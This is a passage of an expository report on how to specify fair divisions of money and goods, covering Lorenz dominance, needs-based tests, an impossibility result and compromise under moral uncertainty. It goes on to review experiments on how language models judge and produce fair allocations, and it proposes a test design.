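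Lorenz curves therefore remove the need to choose a measure of inequality in such cases, but the specifier still has to choose the unit and the currency.

It is less clear how often the method gives an answer. Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti say in *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves* that the curves cross in most cases. But *Reducing Inequalities Among Unequals* cites applications in which dominance tests ranked a significant fraction of all pairs. Both claims could be right, since a significant fraction can be less than half.

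Checking whether a few standard measures agree is not a reliable shortcut. *Approximating unanimity orderings* tested this with income data for 80 countries. Three or four measures predicted Lorenz dominance with 99 percent accuracy, but only if two of them focused on the very top and very bottom of the distribution. The measures researchers normally use could miss most cases where Lorenz curves cross.

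### Needs that can be ranked but not measured

A plain Lorenz comparison treats a family of four with $1,600 the same as a single person with $1,600. People may agree that the family needs more money without agreeing on how much more. *Income Distribution and Differences in Needs* (Atkinson and Bourguignon, 1987) develops a test for such cases that requires only a ranking of household types from most to least needy.

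The test compares the running totals of two distributions, first for the neediest type alone, then adding the next neediest type, and so on until it includes everyone. A distribution passes if its running totals are at least as high as the other's at every stage.

Suppose two families of four have $1,600 and $2,400 a month, and two single people have $1,800 and $3,000. The city could use either of two plans to give the poorer family another $600. Under the first plan, the money comes from the richer single person, and under the second, it comes from the poorer one.

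| Stage | Running total | Now | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families only | Poorer family | $1,600 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Families only | Both families | $4,000 | $4,600 | $4,600 |
| Everyone | Poorest household | $1,600 | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| Everyone | Poorest two | $3,400 | $4,000 | $3,400 |
| Everyone | Poorest three | $5,800 | $6,400 | $5,800 |
| Everyone | All four | $8,800 | $8,800 | $8,800 |

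The first plan passes. The second fails because it would leave the poorest household with $1,200 instead of $1,600, so whether it is an improvement depends on the equivalence scale. Under the square-root scale, the second plan narrows the gap between the poorer single person and the poorer family from $1,000 to $100. If a family needs no more than a single person, the plan widens that gap from $200 to $1,000.

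In *Welfare Comparisons*, Lambert and Ramos prove that a plan that passes is an improvement under every equivalence scale that gives needier households a larger divisor. Their proof weights households by their scale and covers a broad class of ways to add up welfare, but not all of them. The city could therefore adopt the first plan without settling the argument about scales.

The test assumes that an extra dollar does less good for any household as its income rises. It also assumes that an extra dollar does more good for a needier household than for a less needy one with the same income, and that this difference shrinks as incomes rise, until it hardly matters which of two very rich households gets the dollar. Someone who thinks that a disability adds as much to the value of a dollar at high incomes as at low ones would reject the assumption that the difference shrinks.

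The test helps little with the original fund. If B is the needier household, only B counts in the first stage, so the smallest possible award to A is best. In the second stage, it is better to raise the lower of the two incomes, which is A's as long as A gets less than $1,150. The stages conflict for any two awards up to that amount, so the test rules out only awards above $1,150. It doesn't rule out giving B everything, because it sets no limit on how much needier B might be. Lambert and Ramos mention work by Fleurbaey, Hagneré and Trannoy that puts limits on the scale and gives a test for that case.

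Lambert and Ramos also give an example of a plan that fails even though they expect most analysts to approve of it. Three couples have incomes of 4, 6 and 8, and three single people have 6 each. Each single person gives 1 to a couple, and each couple gets another 1 from outside. The couples now have 6, 8 and 10, and the single people have 5 each. The couples are better off, so the plan passes the first stage. But the three poorest households now have 15 between them instead of 16, so it fails the second. Lambert and Ramos propose a weaker test, which the plan passes, but it also assumes that a transfer between people with a given income gap does more good when both are poor.

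### When people want different goods

When there are several goods, someone specifying a fairness principle might try to avoid choosing what to equalize by approving only transfers from one person to another who has less of every good. If Omar has more rice and more milk than Ruth, giving her some of his rice and milk narrows both gaps. This seems safe whichever good matters more.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, show that the principle conflicts with the Pareto principle, which is just as hard to reject. Under the Pareto principle, one allocation is better than another if everyone prefers it.

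Two people are enough to show the conflict. A unit of rice is worth 2 to Ruth and 1 to Omar, and a unit of milk is worth 1 to Ruth and 2 to Omar.

| Allocation | Ruth's rice and milk | Omar's rice and milk | Value to Ruth | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 and 1 | 11 and 7 | 19 | 25 |
| X | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Y | 4 and 10 | 4 and 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Z | 7 and 11 | 1 and 9 | 25 | 19 |

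1. In W, Omar has more of both goods. Moving 1 rice and 3 milk from him to Ruth produces X, so the transfer principle favours X over W.
2. Ruth and Omar both prefer W to Y, so W is better than Y.
3. In Z, Ruth has more of both goods. Moving 3 rice and 1 milk from her to Omar produces Y, so the transfer principle favours Y over Z.
4. Ruth and Omar both prefer Z to X, so Z is better than X.

X is therefore better than W, which is better than Y, which is better than Z, which is better than X, so no ranking can satisfy both principles. The principles conflict because the transfers equalize quantities without regard to who likes what. X gives Omar as much rice and milk as Ruth, but most of it is rice, which he cares less about.

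Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that the conflict arises whenever at least two people have different preferences, however small the difference. It doesn't help to give one principle priority and use the other only for pairs of allocations that the first doesn't rank. In the example, the two principles never apply to the same pair, so the circle remains.

The conflict arises only in some settings. The example depends on two different stocks of food, since W and X divide 20 rice and 8 milk while Y and Z divide 8 rice and 20 milk. The principles are compatible when two people share a single fixed stock, but they conflict when three or more people share one. They are also compatible if everyone has the same preferences or if there is only one good, so a city that hands out only cash avoids the problem.

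Fleurbaey and Trannoy think comparing quantities still makes sense when nobody has reliable information about preferences, or when it would be wrong to use it. They give the example of the black market in kidneys, which shows what poor people would accept for a kidney, but few of us would want that price to affect who gets one. Neither condition seems to apply to food parcels, since the specifier can ask people whether they want rice or milk.

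### Splitting the difference

Where dominance leaves a range of awards, the city could choose one somewhere in the middle. The table shows three ways to choose it, first with all five readings and then with the two $600 readings counted as one.

| Compromise | What it minimizes | Five readings | $600 counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the extremes | the largest departure from any reading | $655 | $655 |
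| Mean | the sum of squared departures | $550 | $537.50 |
| Median | the sum of departures | $600 | $420 |

(With $600 counted once, every award from $240 to $600 minimizes the sum of departures, and $420 is the middle of that range.)

Counting matching awards only once makes the result erratic. If B's income were $1,601 instead of $1,600, the square-root reading would give A $600.33. The city would then have five different awards to consider, and the median would return to $600. One more dollar of income for B would raise A's award by $180.

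It makes more sense to count readings, but then the result depends on who draws up the list. If B consists of two adults and two children, the modified OECD scale would give A about $565 and the original scale about $392. Adding both readings lowers the median from $600 to $565. The midpoint doesn't move, because it depends only on the extremes, but for the same reason a single unusual reading can shift it. Adding the readings based on a whole year's money, which give A nothing or everything, lowers the midpoint from $655 to $600.

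All these figures measure how far an allocation departs from a reading by counting the dollars that go to the wrong household, and that choice of unit is itself an assumption. The city could instead measure the inequality that each reading is meant to remove. Each extra dollar for A changes the gap between household incomes by $2, because A gains a dollar and B loses one. It changes the gap between incomes per person by only $1.25, because four people share B's loss. If the city minimizes the largest gap that remains under any reading, A gets about $769. A then has $1,269, which is $762 less than B's total income and $762 more than B's income per person.

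Using percentages doesn't determine a single split either, because the result depends on whose awards the city uses. A's awards range from $160 to $1,150, and the proportional midpoint is $429, since $429 is about 2.7 times $160 and $1,150 is about 2.7 times $429. But if the city applies the same method to B's awards, which range from $50 to $1,040, B gets $228 and A gets $972.

### Weighting readings by credence

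The compromises so far give every reading on the list the same weight, even one that hardly anyone holds. A specifier could instead weight each reading by credence, or how likely it is to be right. This reduces the influence of far-fetched readings, and splitting a reading into two variants doesn't increase its total weight if the variants divide its credence between them.

But the specifier still has to compare how bad mistakes are under different readings. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty, the question of how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, face the same problem. One theory might measure harm in lives and another in broken promises, and neither includes a way to work out how many broken promises are as bad as a death.

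Suppose the specifier has a credence of 0.6 in equal awards per person, which gives A $240, and 0.4 in equal awards per household, which gives A $600.

| What counts as the loss | Expected loss if A gets $240 | Expected loss if A gets $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars given to the wrong household | 0.4 × 360 = 144 | 0.6 × 360 = 216 |
| The gap that the reading is meant to close | 0.4 × 720 = 288 | 0.6 × 450 = 270 |

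By the first measure A should get $240, and by the second $600. An award of $240 leaves $960 for household B, so the gap between the households, shown in the bottom row, is $720. An award of $600 gives A's one member $600 and each of B's members $150, so the gap between members is $450.

One proposed solution puts every reading on a common scale, on which the best available award has a loss of 0 and the worst a loss of 1. If A could get anything from nothing to $1,200, an award of $240 has a loss of 0.6 under the household reading, and an award of $600 has a loss of 0.375 under the person reading. The expected losses are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for $240 and 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225 for $600, so A gets $600. But if the council first rules out awards below $240 or above $600, each reading's best award becomes the other's worst. The expected losses are then 0.4 for $240 and 0.6 for $600, so A gets $240.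 The result changes even though none of the awards ruled out was best under either reading.

The specifier could avoid these comparisons by following whichever reading has the highest credence. But this rule ignores how much is at stake under the other readings, and its result depends on how finely the specifier divides them. If the specifier splits the 0.6 credence in counting persons into 0.35 for equal awards and 0.25 for equal final incomes, the household reading, at 0.4, becomes the one with the highest credence.

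Weighting by credence is still a sensible way to use uncertain evidence if one measure of loss is clearly appropriate or if several give the same answer. The specifier should work out the award under at least two measures before relying on it.

### When to compromise and when to ask

The easiest cases are those where one allocation is best under every reading. If the two households had the same income and the same members, all five readings would give each of them $600. Less obvious cases sometimes have a robust answer too. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) studies the allocation that does the most for the worst-off person, then for the next worst-off, and so on. It proves that this allocation Lorenz dominates every other if people's valuations have a certain simple structure, in which each further item is worth −1, 0 or one fixed positive amount to the person who receives it.

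There may be no allocation that is acceptable under several readings. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019) shows that sometimes no solution Lorenz dominates all the others. Suppose three people can end up with either 2, 2 and 8 or 1, 5 and 6. The poorest person has more under the first option, but the poorest two together have more under the second (6 rather than 4), so neither option Lorenz dominates the other.

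A specifier can then use dominance to shorten the list and let the people affected choose from what remains. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) describes this approach for groups of agents who agree that fairer outcomes are better. A program removes every plan that is Lorenz dominated by another, and the agents negotiate over the rest. The list can still be too long to read. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) constructs a problem in which none of the plans it considers is eliminated, and notes that finding all the remaining plans may be infeasible in large problems.

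A compromise works best when people care how close the award is to the one they prefer. A resident who wanted $600 for household A might be content with $655. But a compromise works badly when people care about the principle. None of the five readings makes $655 an equal share, so a resident who wants the city to treat households equally and another who wants it to treat persons equally could both feel that the city had ignored them. If people mind a small departure from their preferred award as much as a large one, $600 is a better choice because it matches two readings exactly.

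Every award from $160 to $1,150 equalizes incomes under some equivalence scale between 1 and 4, so the city can't justify $655 just by showing that it equalizes them under a scale of 1.86. If the city chose the scale after the award, it would only be presenting a compromise as a principle, and residents would find it harder to object.

Asking is better when the remaining awards are far apart and the residents probably have a view. Even at $655, the city could be giving $495 to the wrong household, and asking a short question might prevent that. If the residents disagree, a compromise is easier to justify, and they can choose the kind of compromise.

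Under all five readings, A gets at least $160 and B at least $50. The city can pay those amounts at once and hold back the other $990 until it has an answer to its question.

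## How language models read a request to divide fairly

A city official who doesn't want to wait for residents' answers could give a language model the facts about the two households and ask it to divide the $1,200 fairly. The model would probably reply with two amounts, based on a unit, a currency, a baseline and a period that the official never specified.

Researchers have tested language models both as allocators and as judges of other people's allocations. But most of these tests specify in the prompt what should be equal and between whom, so they show how strictly a model applies a given reading but provide little evidence of which one it adopts when the request doesn't specify one.

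### Four pirates and ten items

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada. The models were Phi-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of DeepSeek, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent of the seven. Each person had judged ten divisions in 2024, and each model answered every person's questions in the same order, giving about 1,500 answers per model.

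In every question, the participant is one of four pirates who have found ten items, including a trophy and a rum barrel. Each item is worth between $1 and $50 to the participant. In one example, the treasure is worth $241 to you, and you get a jacket and a rum barrel, together worth $58. You value the other three pirates' shares at $17, $73 and $93. The table applies five standards of fairness to your share.

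| Standard | What it requires | Your $58 share |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | You don't prefer anyone else's share | fails, since two shares are worth more to you |
| Proportional | You get at least a quarter of the total value | fails, since a quarter is $60.25 |
| Envy-free up to one item | Removing one item from a share you envy would end the envy | passes; without its $40 diamond, the $93 share is worth $53 |
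| Proportional up to one item | One more item would bring you up to a quarter | passes; a $48 silver brick would bring you to $106 |
| Maximin share | You get at least what you could guarantee yourself by making four bundles and taking the worst | passes, since you could guarantee $57 |

Han and colleagues also used two extreme cases. The participant gets at least half the total value in one and slightly less than the maximin share in the other.

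People and models ranked the standards in much the same order. When they could see all the shares, both approved most often of envy-free divisions, then proportional ones, and treated the three weaker standards about the same. But the models were stricter. People accepted shares that met only a weaker standard about half the time, while the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did.

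The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55 and 67 percent of the time. Phi-4, one of the smallest, came closest, and GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 percent of answers. Agreement was highest for very large and very small shares, where people also agreed most with each other.

Each of these questions involves a single division, in which individual pirates' shares are compared by the dollar value each pirate places on the items. The models' strictness therefore shows how much inequality in dollar value they accept, but not whether they would have compared dollars, items or something else if the prompt had listed only the items.

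Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with prizes or disaster relief supplies, and found no systematic change in how often models called a share fair. The prompts still gave only dollar values, so the models had no needs to compare, even in the refugee version, where need might be expected to matter more than what someone would pay for a radio.

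Personas had no consistent effect either. The researchers added a sentence describing the model as a generous person who cares about others, or as a selfish one who doesn't. The generous persona made some models more willing to accept shares that met the weaker standards, but it made some Gemini models less willing to accept envy-free shares. An official therefore can't rely on a line such as "you are a fair and caring administrator" to move a model towards a particular reading.

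### How the question supplies a standard

Han and colleagues varied what participants saw and what they had to decide. Some saw only their own share, while others saw everyone's, and some of the second group also learned how much the other pirates valued the shares. Participants decided either whether their share was acceptable or whether they wanted to swap with another pirate.

For three of the models, the researchers also examined the reasoning written before each answer. Another language model labelled the main criterion in each piece of reasoning, and a second one, used as a check, mostly agreed with the labels.

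| What the prompt shows | Question | Most common criterion | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your own share | Is it acceptable? | a quarter of the total value | 75–100% |
| All shares and your valuations | Is it acceptable? | a quarter of the total value | 28–47% |
| All shares and everyone's valuations | Is it acceptable? | no envy | 56–95% |
| All shares | Do you want to swap? | your own payoff | 65–97% |

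(The last row leaves out envy-free divisions. For those, the models usually mentioned the absence of envy whatever the question was.)

The pattern in the first row is partly unavoidable, because nobody can check for envy without seeing the other shares. The change between the second and third rows may come from the information in the prompts. In Han and colleagues' example prompts, the second version states the total value of the treasure, whereas the third omits it and gives your value for each pirate's share. A model can still add up the shares to find the total, but comparing them is easier. If this explains the change, the models are behaving like people, who tend to equalize whatever quantity appears in the question.

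Wording also affected how often people and models judged a share fair. People called 73 percent of shares acceptable, but turned down a swap only 31 percent of the time. Phi-4 dropped similarly, from 63 to 26 percent. GPT-5.6-Terra hardly changed, at 30 and 26 percent, and the larger DeepSeek model, R1, rose from 25 to 46 percent. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" made all the models stricter, but had less effect on the advanced reasoning models.

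Whoever makes these judgments has a stake in the outcome, and the swaps show that this matters. When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model accepted it more than 80 percent of the time, while people accepted it less than half the time. Most models never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, though a substantial share of people did. A model might be more generous as an impartial official, but this experiment didn't test this.

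### Writing a division or picking one

Hosseini and Khanna put four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) in the official's position. They used the tables of goods that Herreiner and Puppe had given to students in Bonn, and asked the models 100 times per problem for the fairest allocation.

The models often produced envy-free allocations. Across the problems, 51 percent of Claude's answers were envy-free, compared with 44 percent of the students' answers. But the models rarely gave all recipients the same value unless the allocation had another advantage, such as being envy-free. In one problem with four goods, 33 percent of the students chose the allocation that gave every recipient a value of 45. GPT-4o produced it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

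Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models a list of options, mostly the students' most popular answers, and asked them to pick the fairest. The table shows how often each model chose perfectly equal values.

| Model | Writing an allocation | Picking from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | over 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | over 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | under 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | under 1% |

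(The figures are for the same problem with four goods, except that the menu figures for Gemini and Llama cover five problems.)

GPT-4o seems to give equal value little weight when it writes its own allocations, but to put it above almost everything else when it chooses from a menu. This may be because equal values are hard to find, and picking from a menu removes the need to search. The models' explanations describe handing out goods one at a time to whoever values them most, which often avoids envy but rarely makes everyone's total the same.

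A test with personas supports this explanation. When the prompt described the model as someone who cares about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o minimized it in only about 17 percent of its answers, and the other models almost never did. If models fail to equalize values even when the prompt favours doing so, their failure to do so unprompted is weak evidence about which currency they use to interpret fairness.

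The difficulty of finding the equal allocation can't explain everything, since Gemini and Llama didn't choose it even when it was on the menu. The menu itself also affects the choice, as telling the models what share of people had chosen each option significantly changed which one they picked most often. To identify a model's currency, an official would need to see it favour the same one in both kinds of task, and the result would apply only to the problems tested. Newer models are probably better at finding the equal allocation, so the gap between the two tasks may have shrunk since 2024.

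The problems that include money give a better clue about what the models equalize. In one of them, most students used the money to give all three recipients the same value. GPT-4o did so in only 8 percent of its attempts and Gemini in 2 percent, while Claude and Llama never did.

When recipients agreed on what each good was worth, every model except GPT-4o split the cash evenly. This can be a mistake. Suppose two people both value one good at 40 and another at 30, and there are 10 units of cash. If each person gets one good and half the cash, they end up with 45 and 35. If the person with the less valuable good gets all the cash, both end up with 40 and neither envies the other.

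These models divided the cash equally even though this left the totals unequal, much like the planners in Exley and Kessler's experiments who equalized the tokens they were handling. The result doesn't show whether the models chose equal cash over equal totals or overlooked the totals, but an official would get the same division either way.

### Counting tasks

The way a test is scored can also determine what counts as a benefit. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models distribute tasks, which were questions in mathematics and general knowledge, among 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The researchers treated each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off.

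Their measure of fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient has received since the start. It ignores whether the recipient solved the tasks and how much work they took. Suppose two recipients get ten tasks each, and one solves nine while the other solves two. The Gini coefficient is 0 for tasks received but 0.32 for tasks solved. If the recipients were people who would rather be doing something else, those with more tasks would be worse off.

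The final score multiplies fairness by efficiency, which is the number of solved tasks relative to the cost of the recipients' answers. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest final score of the 20 models, with a fairness of 0.59, and GPT-5 had the lowest, with a fairness of 0.42. Assigning tasks at random had a fairness of 0.82 and a higher final score than 15 of the models. Giving each task to the recipient who had received the fewest so far scored higher than all 20 models.

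Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards efficiency at the expense of equality. That fits what the models did, but the setup may have contributed. The Gini coefficient covers the whole run of tasks, while the models' prompts kept only the last three turns. The models received the current Gini coefficient as feedback, which showed that the distribution was unequal, but unless the feedback also listed each recipient's total, they couldn't easily work out who was behind. A model might therefore spread the last few tasks evenly and still leave large differences over the whole run.

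The balance also shifted with the instructions. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Offering the models rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness by 0.08 on average. These results show how instructions affect equality in the number of tasks, but not whether a model would have chosen to count tasks on its own.

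### One kidney and two patients

Most language models favour equal chances in at least one setting. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) adapted an earlier study of people's views on kidney transplants. Patient A has always lived healthily, while patient B used to drink heavily, smoke or use drugs but has stopped. The participant can give the only kidney to A or B, or let chance decide. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning.

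| Who decided | Chose patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Almost all the other answers from models left the decision to chance. In a related set of questions, the models rated B's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost exactly the same as people did. But they thought it more unfair than people did to let that behaviour decide who gets the kidney, rating the unfairness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

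The preference for chance held when Hosseini and colleagues reworded the option as flipping a coin, and when they asked about the allocation without first asking about responsibility. Most models also preferred chance in similar cases about lung cancer treatment and hip replacements. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave the kidney to patient B in about a fifth of its answers.

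In earlier work by Dickerson and colleagues, models rarely chose to flip a coin in a similar setting. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their scenario, in which the patients are alike except for a behaviour that most models do not accept as a reason to favour anyone. If they are right, models may default to equal chances when they find no such reason.

The experiment shows that a model can accept a fact about someone and still leave it out of the allocation. An official who checks that a model has correctly understood the households' incomes therefore can't assume that the incomes will affect the awards. The experiment doesn't show that models prefer equal chances to other kinds of equality, because nobody can equalize the results with a single kidney, and chance was the only option that treated the patients equally.

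### "Evenly" across library branches

Only one of these studies leaves the unit somewhat open, and it wasn't designed to test this. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) examined whether models contradict themselves when a moral question is rephrased. In one of its four scenarios, the manager of a public library system can expand busy branches or distribute resources "evenly across smaller branches". One prompt adds that an even distribution gives every citizen an equal right to library services wherever they live, and asks whether it is morally correct.

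GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, answered that, under an even distribution, "every citizen receives the same nominal level of library services regardless of location". The prompt was about dividing resources between branches, but the answer describes equality between citizens. The drawback given later in the answer is that busy branches would have too little for the many people who depend on them, while small ones would have more than they use.

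Suppose a branch with 9,000 users and a branch with 1,000 share $100,000.

| Method | Busy branch | Small branch | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount per branch | $50,000 | $50,000 | $5.56 and $50.00 |
| Same amount per user | $90,000 | $10,000 | $10.00 and $10.00 |
| $20,000 per branch, then the rest by users | $74,000 | $26,000 | $8.22 and $26.00 |

An even split between branches treats citizens equally if equality is measured by what each branch offers, such as its opening hours, and crowding doesn't matter. It treats them very unequally if equality is measured by money per user. The answer switches from the first measure to the second without any mention of the change. It also switches from comparing branches to comparing citizens, but the prompt had already mentioned citizens, so the model may only have followed its wording.

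GPT-OSS-20B gave similar advice for all three versions of the question that focused on duties. It recommended a minimum level of service at every branch, with the remaining money going mainly to busy branches or to wherever demand was highest. This advice seems to combine counting branches with counting users, but it leaves out the size of the minimum. If the rest is divided by number of users, the busy branch gets $90,000 with no minimum and $50,000 with a minimum of $50,000 per branch, so the manager would still have to decide almost everything that was in dispute.

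Nokhiz and colleagues found no contradictions among these three answers, or among those of the two other small models they tested. Answers can therefore be consistent and still leave the same detail unspecified each time. The researchers did find a contradiction between answers from Llama 3.1 8B in a version that focused on consequences. But the prompts gave different facts. In one, rural users had no alternative to their library, and in another, splitting funding evenly would overwhelm the busy branches. A careful person might also change their advice in response to such a difference.

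### Choosing silently, stating an assumption or asking

A model can respond to an incomplete request in three ways. For the $1,200 fund, it could give each household $600 without explanation, which is a silent choice. It could state its assumption by adding that it had counted households rather than people. Or it could ask which the official meant.

The model can arrive at the same payment whether or not it states its assumption, but stating it lets the official see that there was a choice to make. Asking the official first delays the payment and helps only if the official knows what the residents want, which may not be any clearer to the official than to the model.

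Most of the tests so far couldn't distinguish these three behaviours, because they asked for a specific kind of answer.

| Task | What the prompt or score fixes | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pirates' treasure | the unit and each item's value in dollars | yes or no, or a swap |
| Goods and cash | the unit and each recipient's values | an allocation |
| Tasks for 12 recipients | the unit and the number of tasks as the measure | the next recipient |
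| One kidney | two patients and three options | a choice and ratings |
| Library branches | little beyond the two policies | free text |

A model that can answer only "yes" or "no" cannot state an assumption or ask a question, so a silent choice in the pirate experiment is not evidence of how it would behave in conversation. The library question allowed a model to choose silently, state an assumption or ask a question. In one answer, GPT-OSS-20B noted that the decision depends on whether the library's mandate is to give everyone the same access or to do the most good, but it recommended its mixture of the two without asking which mandate applied.

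Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer questions at higher effort. The same may be true of requests to divide money, since a model that reasons for longer may find a plausible reading and stop looking for others. However, in the household tasks they tested, usually only one person's preferences matter, unlike in disputes over shares.

Han and colleagues advise designers to have a model report which criterion it applied when it makes a recommendation. This would make the model's assumption visible with little extra work, even in an automated system where nobody is available to answer questions. But the stated criterion may be wrong. Hosseini and Khanna found that 2024 models sometimes misused definitions of fairness or gave explanations that didn't match their own aims. An official should therefore check that the amounts follow from the stated rule, which takes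 a minute for two households but would require software for two thousand.

### An experiment that would vary the reading

None of these studies keeps the facts fixed while directly varying what is to be equal, or between whom. The closest are the problem with cash, where equal cash and equal total value lead to different divisions, and the library question, where equality between branches and equality between users lead to different divisions. Neither measures how a model's choice changes when the request favours one reading or the other.

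The city's fund could be used for such a test if household B's income were $1,300 instead of $1,600. All five readings would then give different awards, whereas two of them now give household A the same $600.

| Reading | Award to A | Award to B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal award per household | $600 | $600 |
| Equal award per person | $240 | $960 |
| Equal final household income | $1,000 | $200 |
| Equal final income per person | $100 | $1,100 |
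| Equal final income after the square-root scale | $500 | $700 |

Researchers could ask a model to divide the $1,200 into equal shares without specifying the form of the answer. Half the prompts would state B's income as $1,300 for the household, and half as $325 for each of its four members. Because the facts are the same, a model that interprets the request consistently should give the same awards in both versions. If it gives A $600 in the first and $240 in the second, the wording is affecting whether it divides the money by household or by person.

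To test what a model equalizes when asked to divide fairly, researchers could reuse the structure of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's fruit problem, with two versions that differ only in whether they describe needs or tastes. The amounts and the story should be new, since the original problem may be in the model's training data.

A third test could vary the period by telling the model that household A received all of last month's $1,200, then asking it to divide this month's $1,200 equally. A model that divides by household should give each $600 if it considers only this month, and give everything to household B if it considers both months.

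Researchers should start a new conversation for each request and repeat every version many times. With 100 answers per version, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between two versions. They should also record whether each answer contains a stated assumption, a question or neither, and what any question is about. A question only about the households' incomes does not count as identifying the missing unit.

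A second case can show whether a model applied the assumption given in its answer. If that assumption was equal awards per household regardless of income, A's award should stay at $600 when B's income rises to $1,900. If A's award changes, the assumption doesn't describe the rule the model used. Menu versions of the same problems, which list the possible divisions, would show whether the model chooses differently when it doesn't have to work out the amounts itself.

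People should answer the same prompts, because residents may also change their reading with the wording. The official would still need to know whether the model does. If A's award stayed close to $600 in every version of the prompt, the official could treat equal awards per household as the model's default and decide whether to override it. If the award changed with how the prompt described B's income, the official would have to state the unit in the request.
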